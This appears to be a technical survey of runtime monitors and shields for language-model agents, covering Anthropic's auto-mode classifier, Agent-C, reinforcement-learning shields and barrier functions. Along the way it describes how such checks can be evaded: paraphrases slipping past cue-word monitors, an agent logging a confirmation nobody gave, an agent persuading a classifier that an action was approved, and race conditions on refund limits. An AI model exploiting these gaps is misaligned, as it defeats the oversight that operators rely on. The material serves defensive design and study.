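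One such rule might be that an assistant may discuss an account only if the user has already proved their identity. Because the rule depends only on the past, it is either true or false at each message, and the monitor never has to wait for later ones. But ordinary temporal logic has no value for "probably". If a model is 60% sure that the user has proved their identity, and the system rounds this up to "yes", the rule is satisfied just as it would be after a successful password check.

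Chen, Kang and Li's *ShieldAgent* (2025) allows for uncertainty in its final decision, which it makes by probabilistic inference over rules. The system first extracts predicates from the agent's proposed action, retrieves the rules that mention them and assigns each predicate a value. It then generates code to check every rule formally and explains any violation.

A probability lets the designer apply the earlier trade-off between misses and false alarms to each action. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, blocking is better when the probability of a violation exceeds 1/(1 + c). This threshold works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which the formal check of each rule doesn't establish. Calibration means, for example, that about 30% of the actions rated at 30% are violations.

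The multi-aspect framework of Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, from the medical evacuation study, keeps the doubt visible in the verdict. It divides each policy into a spatial part (where people and data may go), a temporal part and a part about the meaning of text. Each part returns one of four verdicts, and the most severe one counts:

| Verdict | Default policy | Precautionary policy |
|---|---|---|
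| Satisfied | allow | allow |
| Presumably satisfied | allow | allow |
| Presumably violated | ask the operator | refuse |
| Violated | refuse | refuse |

"Presumably" here means that a heuristic, such as a test of free text, produced the judgment. Later events may settle an "undecided" verdict, but they don't make a doubtful reading of a sentence any more certain. A heuristic can't produce a definite violation by itself, so under the default policy its judgment leads to a question for the operator.

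Detecting one of the test attacks requires all three parts. An aircraft has a protective medical marking, which it may keep only while everything it carries serves its medical function. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line and amends the cargo list. The structured field still contains "cargo", but the free text mentions ammunition. Each step passes when checked on its own, and the violation occurs when the aircraft crosses the line. To refuse the crossing, the monitor has to keep a record of the marking, track the aircraft's position and interpret the free text.

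With all three parts and the precautionary policy, none of the nine attacks succeeded, and the monitor refused none of the nine benign runs. Under the default policy, one attack counted as successful because the monitor asked the operator instead of refusing. When Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues removed the text monitor but gave the other two parts correct labels for the existing records, three attacks still succeeded. One used a supposedly anonymous summary that still identified the patient, and no label could cover it in advance because the agent hadn't written it yet.

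These results are weak evidence about reading comprehension, because the text monitor was only a fixed list of cue words. A paraphrase that avoids those words defeats the monitor, and its output shows no uncertainty, because a "presumably" verdict appears only when a cue matches. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues propose replacing the list with a calibrated classifier that can abstain, but they haven't tested one.

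CaMeLoT checks an agent's plan before it runs. It ranks values that a language model extracted from text as less trustworthy than even raw output from untrusted tools, so it doesn't have to judge whether the model's answer is correct. One of its rules forbids the agent from blocking an internet address that came from such a value. The rule is predictable, but it also stops the agent from blocking addresses that the model read correctly.

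### What the judging model should read

A model that judges whether a predicate holds needs enough of the transcript to answer correctly, but each extra passage may mislead it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company handled this in its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier replaces the user's approval of individual actions. Exact rules are applied first, and they allow edits inside the project folder and tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

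The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tools' outputs. The agent could mislead the classifier by writing that an action is safe because the user already approved it, and tool outputs can contain planted instructions. But if the agent deletes job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up, because it doesn't see the query's output.

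Anthropic tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also read the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked some that users had clearly requested.

It first applies a fast yes-or-no filter that leans toward blocking, then a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

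| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Unauthorized actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Even a 0.4% false-block rate would give a 33% chance of at least one false block in 100 actions, if the mistakes were independent. Anthropic makes this tolerable by telling the agent why an action was blocked, so it can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. Three independent false blocks in a row would be extremely rare, but an agent that retries a similar command may well be misjudged the same way again.

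Most of the misses that Anthropic examined also share a cause. The classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. This is the harmful mistake from the *consents* example, and Anthropic hasn't found a change to the instructions that fixes it without doing more harm than good.

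BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a secondhand summary of a harsher test, which varied how clearly users expressed their requests and how much damage an action could do. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). The results suggest that the error rate depends heavily on how precisely people give instructions. The 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the scenarios concentrate on unclear consent, where Anthropic also found most of its misses.

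Anthropic later gave the classifier more information from a safer source, namely facts about the code repository, such as whether it is public and whether it contains unsaved work (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A command that sends code to a repository may be routine if the repository is private, but it leaks the code if the repository is public. Without knowing which it is, the classifier might not be able to tell the two runs apart. After these and related changes, the miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

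In another test, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands. A group of 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one such command among ordinary requests, rejected only 13.6%. They weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Still, human approval of each action isn't a reliable ground truth for a monitor either.

Anthropic's selection suits the question of whether a user authorized an action, but checking other predicates requires other parts of the transcript. A model that looks for dangerous medical advice has to read the agent's reply. A model that checks whether a message paraphrases a medical file has to read both, and the file could contain planted instructions. The designer could give that check to an isolated model that answers only "yes" or "no", as in Fides, so that planted text can at most cause a wrong answer.

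## Shields from reinforcement learning

Anthropic's classifier checks each action when the agent requests it. Preventing some violations requires intervening earlier, at an action that breaks no rule itself but makes the violation unavoidable, as when a car approaching a cliff accelerates until it can no longer stop before the edge.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some of the actions it tries may be harmful. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to compute in advance a shield that blocks any action that would leave the program unable to keep a given safety rule. To get the same guarantee for a language-model agent, a designer needs a finite list of actions, a model of the environment, a safe action in every state the agent reaches, and a shield that checks every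 action before it can affect the environment.

### From the environment to a list of allowed actions

The construction has five steps:

1. An observer function maps each state of the environment to a label from a small set. It does the same job as the observation function of an agent's monitor.
2. An engineer writes an abstract model of the environment as a finite automaton that reads pairs of a label and an action. No sequence of pairs that the real environment can produce may lead this automaton to its error state. The model is therefore an over-approximation of the environment.
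3. The rule becomes a second automaton that reads the same pairs. The two automata run side by side, and each state g of this product combines a state of the rule with a state of the model.
4. The product becomes a game. In each round, a player representing the environment picks a label l, and a player representing the agent picks an action a. The agent's player loses if the rule's automaton reaches its error state while the model's automaton has not.
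5. An algorithm computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent's player can avoid losing forever. It starts with every state that isn't already lost. It then removes any state where some label leaves no action leading to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.

If δ(g, l, a) is the next state of the product, the shield allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

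Every state in W has at least one allowed action for each label, and every allowed action leads to a state in W. An agent that starts in W and takes only allowed actions therefore never breaks the rule, as long as the environment behaves as modeled.

The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any forbidden action with an allowed one. The second arrangement works even if the agent has finished training and has no information about the shield, as is usual when a company deploys someone else's language model. The agent can also submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first allowed action.

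### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 liter flows out per second, and 1 to 2 liters flow in per second when the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn when to open the valve so that heating takes as little energy as possible.

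The rule's automaton only needs to distinguish levels below 1 liter, above 99 liters and in between, and to track how recently the valve changed. The abstract model has to track the level in finer steps to predict how it can change, which is a simple case of the grids engineers use for continuous quantities. The resulting game has 602 states, and solving it produces two thresholds that are not in the rule.

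The first concerns opening the valve. Once open, it stays open for three seconds, and up to 6 liters can flow in during that time if nobody draws water. The level can rise from 93 liters to 99, which is acceptable, but from 94 it can reach 100, which is not. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters.

The second concerns closing the valve. A closed valve stays closed for three seconds, in which up to 3 liters can flow out. If the tank holds 4 liters when the valve closes, at least 1 liter remains, but if it holds 3, it can run dry. So when the tank is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters.

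The shield forbids opening the valve at 94 liters because the worst case allowed by the model would lead to a violation, even though the actual inflow may be slow and someone may be using water. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is no stricter than the model requires. For every action it forbids, some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far could produce a violation whatever the agent did next. A more precise model therefore lets the shield permit more actions. If the engineer knew that the inflow never exceeded 1 liter per second, the agent could open the valve at up to 96 liters.

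### Where the guarantee lapses

Suppose the valve wears out and lets in 3 liters per second. The agent opens it at 93 liters, which the shield allows, and after three seconds the tank holds 102 liters and overflows.

The shield could have detected the fault after one second, because the level had risen from 93 to 96 and the model allows a rise of at most 2. In the game, a rise larger than the model allows moves the play to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, from which the agent's player always wins. Since the play can never leave that state, the shield allows every action from then on.

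The game has to count broken assumptions as wins for the agent, because otherwise the environment's player could win by ignoring the model, and no action would ever be safe. The shield therefore guarantees only that the rule's automaton cannot reach its error state unless the model's automaton has already reached its own. A designer can at least treat entry into the paradise state as an alarm and hand control to a person.

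The model has to be broad enough to cover everything the environment can do, but if it is too broad, the agent can't win. If the model allowed the level to jump by any amount, for example, the environment's player could flood the tank at any moment. The starting state would then lie outside W, and there would be no shield.

### When every action carries some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In many environments this rules out almost every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine how likely each next state is.

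For each action, their method computes the lowest probability of an eventual violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. If the safest action available has risk r*, an action with risk r is allowed when

δ · r ≤ r*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With δ = 0.5 and a safest action at 1%, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2%. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of actions, although even the safest one may be dangerous.

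The method limits the risk of each step relative to the alternatives, but not the risk of the whole run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example with three stages. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk of failure, and at each of the first two the agent can take an action that adds a 10% risk of immediate failure. Taking one of these actions gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and taking both gives 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the risky action both times, because half of 19% is less than the unavoidable 10%. If the company's limit is 20%, the agent can therefore exceed it. To enforce the limit, the shield has to store the first risk and count it when evaluating the second.

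Heck and colleagues also prove that even a shield with perfect memory can't always guarantee safety without interfering with agents that are already safe. For example, a coin toss might send an agent to room A or room B, where it can choose a harmless action or one that certainly breaks the rule. The agent is safe if its chance of breaking the rule is at most 50%. An agent that would choose the harmful action in only one room is safe, but one that would choose it in both always breaks the rule. When an agent chooses the harmful action in A, the shield can't find out what it would have done in B. Allowing the harmful action in both rooms is therefore unsafe, but forbidding it in either room interferes with an agent that was already safe.

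A limit on the probability of a violation applies to the set of possible runs, much as a limit on mean response time does, but the shield receives only one run. This problem does not arise when the limit is zero, because any single violating run is then unacceptable.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it didn't take. It never interferes with an agent that is within the limit, but the total risk can exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths. It keeps the risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the same actions as a classical shield. Their "saturated" shields fall between the two. They keep the risk within the limit and couldn't allow any more behavior without exceeding it. For example, one permits the harmful action in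 room A but never in room B.

A shield of this kind can be built from logs by adding each recorded choice only if the worst-case risk stays within the limit. The shield can keep growing between runs, but updating it during a run can push the total risk over the limit, even though each version of the shield is safe by itself.

### When the probabilities are unknown

These shields also need correct probabilities, which designers usually have to estimate from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimate with an interval and design the shield for the worst values inside the intervals. The shield also tracks a violation budget, the amount of risk the agent may still take. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the agent stays within its risk limit, so the guarantee holds with the same confidence as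 the intervals, for example 95%.

More data narrows the intervals but never reduces them to a single value. If a tool has worked in all 100 trials, the 95% interval still includes failure rates up to 3.6%, and no number of trials can prove that something never happens. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer has a list of the possible transitions or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability.

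They tested the method on three simulated environments, including the game Pac-Man. Shields built from plain estimates often missed the required safety level when data was scarce. The robust shields met it, but the agent earned less reward until more data was available. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield was possible. Each measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof supports the guarantee more than the tests do.

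Intervals of this kind describe a tool that fails at random much better than they describe an attacker. An attacker can study the shield and write a malicious web page with it in mind, so the frequency of attacks in past data does not bound the probability of the next one.

The method also lets an abstraction merge two states only if they have the same labels, offer the same actions, and have the same possible probabilities of moving to each abstract state. A monitor that only reports violations doesn't need the last two conditions.

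Suppose an agent has just changed a customer's order. In one state the undo tool still works, and in another the time limit for undoing has passed. A monitor that checks whether a supervisor approved the change can treat the two states as the same. A shield that does so might wrongly assume the agent can undo a risky change, and allow it. The actions available to a language-model agent change often, as permissions expire and servers disconnect, so a shield's abstraction has to include which tools currently work.

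### Arranging a finite list of actions

The game requires a finite set of actions, but a language model produces text. A designer can still define a finite set if the agent acts through a narrow interface. *SafeTap*, by Rodríguez and Sánchez, does this for a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in ordinary language.

A language model translates each command into 17 bits, which encode gait, speed, turning direction, each foot's contact with the ground, and whether the robot crouches or jumps. This gives 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible actions. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances. The shield enforces rules such as "speed at most 3 on slippery ground" and "no jumping on a low battery", and replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one.

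Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 scenarios of 1,000 steps each, spread over four types of robot:

| Who gives the commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language model | 560 | 0 |
| A language model that also receives an explanation of each correction | 356 | 0 |

The shield took about a tenth of a millisecond per step. The explanations reduced the number of unsafe proposals but didn't eliminate them. In a separate test with odd commands, such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield lowered the average speed from 10.95 to 7.08. Rodríguez and Sánchez don't report how many tasks the robot completed, so it's unclear how much the shield hindered its work.

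The zeros follow from the shield's construction as long as the environment behaves as the model assumes, and a simulator can be made to do that. For example, one assumption is that the slope changes by at most two levels per step. The simulated slope obeys that bound, but a real curb might exceed it. The shield also doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct. "Yeah, we are going to a picnic!" becomes a valid action that breaks no rule, whatever the speaker meant.

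For a customer-service agent, the predicates reduce infinitely many possible calls to a few combinations of answers, which is enough for a shield that only blocks actions. A shield that replaces actions also needs a way to construct the new call. For example, the game might determine that the agent should ask for approval, but a program still has to write the request, name the right order and send it to the right supervisor.

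### Letting the model propose again

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call a language model proposes and rejects it if it would break a rule. The model then proposes another call. This resembles the ranked list of Alshiekh and colleagues, except that the model produces the alternatives one at a time, so nobody has to list them in advance.

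One rule for an online shop says that before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up the customer by email. The lookup must have succeeded, and the order must belong to that customer. When the model proposes to open an order, Agent-C does the following:

1. It reads the tool's name and arguments from the model's output.
2. It queries the shop's database for the facts the rule mentions, such as the owner of the order.
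3. It appends the call to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a logic solver, which determines whether any continuation of the run could satisfy the rules.
4. If one could, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.
5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C calls a tool named `emit_error`. This tool only records what went wrong, so that the model has the information at its next step.

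Agent-C can discard only the rejected call and continue from there when it uses an open-weight model, but it has to send the whole prompt again when it uses a commercial model behind a web interface.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench:

| Model and tasks | Runs that kept the policy, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the policy, without → with Agent-C |
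|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

They also wrote 17 shop tasks in which a user tries to get something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 29.4% of these without Agent-C and none with it.

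The agents completed more tasks, which is encouraging because shields usually reduce the number completed. However, part of the gain comes from the scoring. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so an unprotected agent that finished the job but skipped a required step gets no credit. Agent-C also wasn't always ahead. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, AgentSpec completed 38.7% and Agent-C completed 35.8%.

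The 100% figures show that the enforcement worked for the rules as written, but one of those rules may be easy to satisfy without doing what it was meant to require. Some τ-bench policies require the user's confirmation, and Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed` to record it. If the model can call this tool without asking the user, the trace contains a confirmation that nobody gave. The STAC attack exploited the same weakness.

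### Rules that need an environment model

Agent-C has no model of the environment. Its solver checks whether *some* continuation of the run satisfies the rules, whereas solving the safety game determines whether the agent can keep the rules in *every* continuation that the model allows. In the water tank, Agent-C's check would permit opening the valve at 94 liters because the inflow might be slow, but the safety game forbids it.

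For many rules the difference doesn't matter. Under the rule "no refund before approval", a refund in the *waiting* state breaks the rule, and any other action leaves the agent able to keep it, whatever the supervisor or the customer does next. The winning region is therefore the same even if the environment can do anything. This holds for any rule that only forbids actions based on what has already happened, as long as the monitor receives the events the rule mentions. Most of the agent rules discussed so far are of this kind, so their shields don't need an environment model.

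Whether a shield can enforce a rule that requires something to happen can depend on what others do. Suppose the company also requires the agent to pay every accepted claim within ten calls. If the supervisor can stay silent forever, the agent can't keep both rules, and no shield exists. Now suppose the supervisor always approves an accepted claim within five calls of being asked. If the agent asks at its fourth call, the approval arrives by the ninth and the refund can go out at the tenth. If it asks at the fifth, the approval may come too late. So if the agent hasn't asked before its fourth call, the shield allows it only to ask at that call. The shield computes this deadline the same way as the 93-liter threshold.

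A shield's guarantee holds only if its assumptions about the environment are true. If it assumes that a supervisor is available, for example, the guarantee lapses when the supervisor goes on holiday. An engineer can write a mostly accurate model of a ticket system with five statuses, and some researchers learn Markov models from recorded agent traces. But when an agent browses the web or works in a shell, nobody can specify everything the environment won't do, so the guarantee fails for rules that depend on those assumptions.

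### When doing nothing is unsafe

The game guarantees an allowed action in every state of W. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many other shields lack this guarantee, so the agent can reach a state where no action satisfies all the rules at once. They call a shield "proper" if it can return a safe action for every observation and every state of its own memory. Logicians call the underlying property realizability, and Kim and colleagues check it before deployment. If the check fails, the designer has to change the rules or the system.

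The problem looks easier for language-model agents because they can usually decline to make a call. Agent-C relies on this with `emit_error`, which can't break a rule because no rule mentions it. If every rule only prohibits some of the agent's own actions, refusing is always allowed and the assumption holds without further work.

Doing nothing fails as a fallback when the rules require an action or when the situation gets worse by itself. With 1 liter left in the tank and the valve closed, doing nothing can run the tank dry. An agent that asks for approval in time but then waits past the tenth call breaks the refund deadline. Doing nothing also breaks the rule that every customer gets a reply within 24 hours.

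The most awkward cases come in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent shuts down a payment server to install an update, and the shield then blocks the restart because it hasn't been approved. The block follows the rules, but it leaves customers unable to pay. The mistake came earlier, when the shield allowed the shutdown without checking that the agent could restart the server. In the game, the shutdown would lead out of the winning region, so the shield would forbid it until the restart was approved.

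Agent-C can express obligations, such as requiring an agent to close every file it opens, but it can't force the model to meet them. If the model stops while a file is open, the run ends with an error mark. Kamath and colleagues' theorem covers only runs that end without that mark.

The same question applies when the monitor itself crashes. Failing closed means doing nothing, which is a safe default for a bank transfer but not for restarting the payment server. The designer has to choose a fallback for each state, and for some states the right one is an action, such as restoring the previous version or calling a person.

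### Conditions for preventing effects

A shield can only prevent what passes through it. Ferrando turns this into a small theorem. Let L be the set of safe sequences of effects, where every beginning of a safe sequence is also safe. Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far, and x the effect that the agent is about to cause. The shield should release x only if ux, the sequence u followed by x, is in L. Prevention is guaranteed under four conditions:

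- Every effect passes through a point where software can hold it back.
- Checks and effects happen one at a time, so that u is up to date at each check.
- The call waits for a mandatory check, which rejects every x for which ux is not in L.
- A rejection actually stops the call, and so does a failure of the check.

The completed effects always form a safe sequence. At the start nothing has happened, which is safe. After that, a blocked call leaves u unchanged, and a released call extends u to a sequence that the shield has found to be in L.

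A company can meet the first condition for tools it puts behind a single gateway. The condition fails when a script deletes files internally, when any program reaches the payment service by another route, and when the agent delegates work to an agent at another company. In that last case, the shield can hold back the message that delegates the task, but it gets only status updates about what the other agent does.

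The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose each customer can get at most $42 in refunds, and the agent requests two $30 refunds for the same customer at the same moment. If the shield checks both before either goes out, each check finds a total of $0, and the customer gets $60. The shield has to wait for one refund to finish before it checks the next, or reserve the money during the check. Agent-C makes the related assumption that no other process changes the data its rules depend on. If a human colleague edits an order between the check and the call, the result of the check is out of date.

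The theorem covers only allowing and blocking. A shield that replaces a call has to check the replacement too, since it can have effects of its own.

The conditions refer to completed effects, so a rejected refund doesn't stop Ferrando's gate from allowing a later, approved one. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would also allow the later refund, but it would erase events that still matter. If the bank had frozen the account, the reset after a rejected refund would erase the record of the freeze, and the agent's second attempt would go through.

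A released call doesn't always take effect, either. Agent-C's rule for opening orders therefore requires that the customer lookup returned a result. Payments are harder, because sometimes no result comes back. Suppose the shield releases a $30 refund and the connection to the payment company drops. If the monitor counts the refund as paid and it wasn't, the $42 limit blocks a legitimate retry. If the monitor doesn't count it and the payment did go through, the retry pays the customer twice. The shield's own record of calls doesn't show whether the payment went through, so the shield has to check the first refund's status with the payment company before releasing a second.

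## Abstractions from hybrid-systems verification

The hot-water tank is a hybrid system, which means it combines continuous change with discrete switches. The water level rises and falls continuously, while the valve switches between open and closed. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) uses the example of a bouncing ball, whose speed changes smoothly under gravity until it hits the ground and its direction reverses instantly.

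Hybrid systems have infinitely many states, so engineers often verify them using finite abstractions. Part of the method is pure logic and works for any system. The rest relies on the regularity of physical motion, which text doesn't have.

### Why a safe abstraction is enough

Suppose a real system moves from state to state in steps, and an abstract system does the same with fewer states. A simulation relation pairs real states with abstract ones so that:

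- Every real starting state has a partner among the abstract starting states.
- If a is a partner of s and the real system can step from s to s′, the abstract system can step from a to some partner a′ of s′.
- Every partner of an unsafe real state is unsafe.

The abstract system is then an over-approximation, because it has a matching run for every real run and may have others.

If the abstract system can never reach an unsafe state, neither can the real one. In any real run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the starting state s₀ has a partner a₀. The abstract system can step from a₀ to a partner a₁ of s₁, and so on up to a partner aₙ of sₙ. If sₙ were unsafe, aₙ would be too, so the abstract system could reach an unsafe state, contradicting the assumption.

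The converse fails because an abstraction can combine steps that never occur together in a single real run. Suppose it merges approved and unapproved orders into one state, "order ready". New orders enter this state without approval, and approved orders leave it when the agent pays a refund. The abstract system can therefore refund an order that nobody approved, even if the company's software makes this impossible. Engineers call such a run spurious and use it in counterexample-guided refinement to choose which merged states to split.

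### A car that has to stop

A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from speed v, with no reaction time, needs v²/10 meters to stop. At 10 m/s it needs 10 m, so a car 20 m from an obstacle can stop with 10 m to spare.

Suppose an engineer divides distance and speed into a grid, and the car is in the cell covering 20–25 m and 10–15 m/s. A shield that receives only the cell must treat every state in it alike. In the worst corner, 20 m away at 15 m/s, a car needs 22.5 m to stop and hits the obstacle. The shield must therefore reject the whole cell, including the car with 10 m to spare, although only about 4% of the cell's area is unsafe.

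Smaller cells reduce the waste. If the engineer halves both widths, only one of the four new cells still has to be excluded, provided stopping exactly at the obstacle counts as safe. But halving every width multiplies the number of cells by 4 with two quantities and by 1,024 with ten.

A better feature solves the problem without a finer grid. Define the margin as the distance minus the stopping distance:

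h = d − v²/10.

The car can still stop if and only if the margin h is at least zero, so two cells are enough, one for h ≥ 0 and one for h < 0. The margin also stays constant under full braking, because each meter the car travels reduces both the remaining distance and the stopping distance by one meter.

A shield needs more than the margin, however. Suppose it checks the car once a second and the margin is 10 m. A car at 5 m/s can coast until the next check because that uses only 5 m of the margin, but a car at 15 m/s would need 15 m, which is more than it has. The margin is a sufficient observation for telling whether the car can still stop, but the shield also needs the speed to decide whether the car may coast.

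### Changing the coordinates

In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to shields. They transform the system's coordinates, lay a grid over the new ones and solve the safety game on its cells. They prove that a shield that is safe for the cells is also safe for the real states, provided the game includes every cell that an action can reach from any state in the current cell.

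Brorholt and colleagues illustrate that the converse fails with an object that circles a round obstacle and never touches it. On a coarse square grid, every cell contains some state that leads to a cell already marked unsafe, so the whole grid is eventually marked unsafe. When they instead describe the position by its angle and its distance from the center, the distance never changes, and only the cells that overlap the obstacle are marked unsafe.

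They tested the method on three simulated systems:

| System | New coordinates | Number of cells | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | Angle and distance from the center | 176,400 → 27,300 | 161 s → 10 s |
| Ball that must keep bouncing | Mechanical energy and velocity | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle, and angular velocity relative to a fitted curve | 900 → 400 | 0.51 s → 0.24 s |

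The ball's energy stays constant in free fall, much like the car's margin under full braking. The abstraction must also capture the ball's height, because the agent can hit the ball only above a certain height. Energy and velocity together determine the height, but energy and height don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling. When Brorholt and colleagues tried energy and height, every cell became unsafe.

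They had no such constant for the pole. They ran the computation for only three steps on a coarse grid, then fitted a curve to the resulting rough boundary.

The savings are approximate, because the grid sizes were chosen by eye to make the old and new shields look similar. The computation also samples states from each cell instead of covering every state. For the original ball, an analysis that covers every state took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for sampling. Sampling could miss a reachable cell, in which case the proof wouldn't apply.

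A more precise shield also interferes less with the agent. The satellite collects a reward each time it reaches a target area. It earned 1.50 on average under the new shield and 0.79 under the old one.

### Checking that the model still fits

The braking calculation assumes that the car can slow down at 5 m/s². On an icy road that allows only 2 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 25 m to stop, so at a distance of 20 m it will crash even though the formula gives a margin of 10 m.

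*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this gap between the model and the real system. An engineer first proves that a model of the system is safe. While the real system runs, a monitor checks whether the model allows the change between each pair of consecutive measurements. If the model allows it, the safety proof covers that step. Otherwise, the software switches to a fallback action.

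Their example is another water tank, with a maximum level m and a controller that sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. If the level goes from x to x⁺ in t seconds, the step fits the model when

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f·t, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

ModelPlex derives such formulas from the model by automated proof, so that only simple arithmetic is left for run time. Suppose the tank holds at most 100 liters, now contains 99, and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The model then allows an inflow of up to 0.5 liters per second. ModelPlex generates three monitors:

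- The controller monitor checks a decision before it takes effect. It would reject an inflow of 0.8.
- The model monitor checks the result. With an inflow of 0.3, the level should be 99.6 after 2 seconds. If it is 99.9, something is wrong with the valve or the model, although the tank hasn't overflowed.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the next state could become unsafe if the real system deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

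A monitor that only compared the level with 100 would report nothing in any of these cases until the tank overflowed.

Prevention depends on the prediction monitor's stated bound on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no safety guarantee is possible if that deviation is unlimited. ModelPlex would still detect the deviation at the next measurement, but the fallback might then come too late.

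A model can also be too strict. Platzer proves that a ball never rises above its starting height, using a model in which it loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball does lose speed, so it violates the monitor even though it still never rises above its starting height.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function reduces safety to the sign of one number. The number h is at least zero in safe states, and in each of them some action can keep it from becoming negative. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, give the usual condition on the rate at which h changes:

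dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. At h = 0 it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

The car's margin is a barrier function. If the car brakes at b m/s², the margin shrinks by v(1 − b/5) meters per second. With the simple choice α(h) = h, the condition becomes b ≥ 5(1 − h/v). For a car at 10 m/s this gives:

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin | Least braking the filter allows |
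|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | none |
| 15 m | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |

The filter leaves a driver who already brakes hard enough alone and otherwise adds only the braking that is missing.

Finding h is the hard part. Distance alone doesn't work, because it is still positive when the car is 1 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and can't stop in time. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a suitable value from the system's equations. It finds the policy that keeps the system as far from failure as possible, then records how close the system gets to failure under that policy. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that a negative value means the system will fail whatever it does. For the car, the best policy is full braking, and the closest it gets to the obstacle is d − v²/10, the same margin as before.

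### What carries over to language-model agents

Grids suit physical systems because nearby states usually have similar futures, but similar texts can have very different effects. The command `rm -r build/*` empties one folder. With one extra space, `rm -r build /*` tries to delete everything on the machine. Grouping commands by how similar they look would put these two in the same cell. Commands also have no equations of motion from which to compute the states they might lead to.

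Simulation relations also apply to agents, since they are defined without distance or equations. It is difficult, however, to show that every real step has an abstract match. For an arbitrary shell command, the only abstract step certain to match is "anything may have changed", which includes every unsafe state.

Restricting the real system makes this crude abstraction useful. If the agent's commands run in a sandbox that has no network access and lets them write to only one folder, the abstract step becomes "anything in this folder may have changed". We can then prove that the agent can't alter the company's ledger without predicting what any command does, provided the ledger is outside the folder and the sandbox works.

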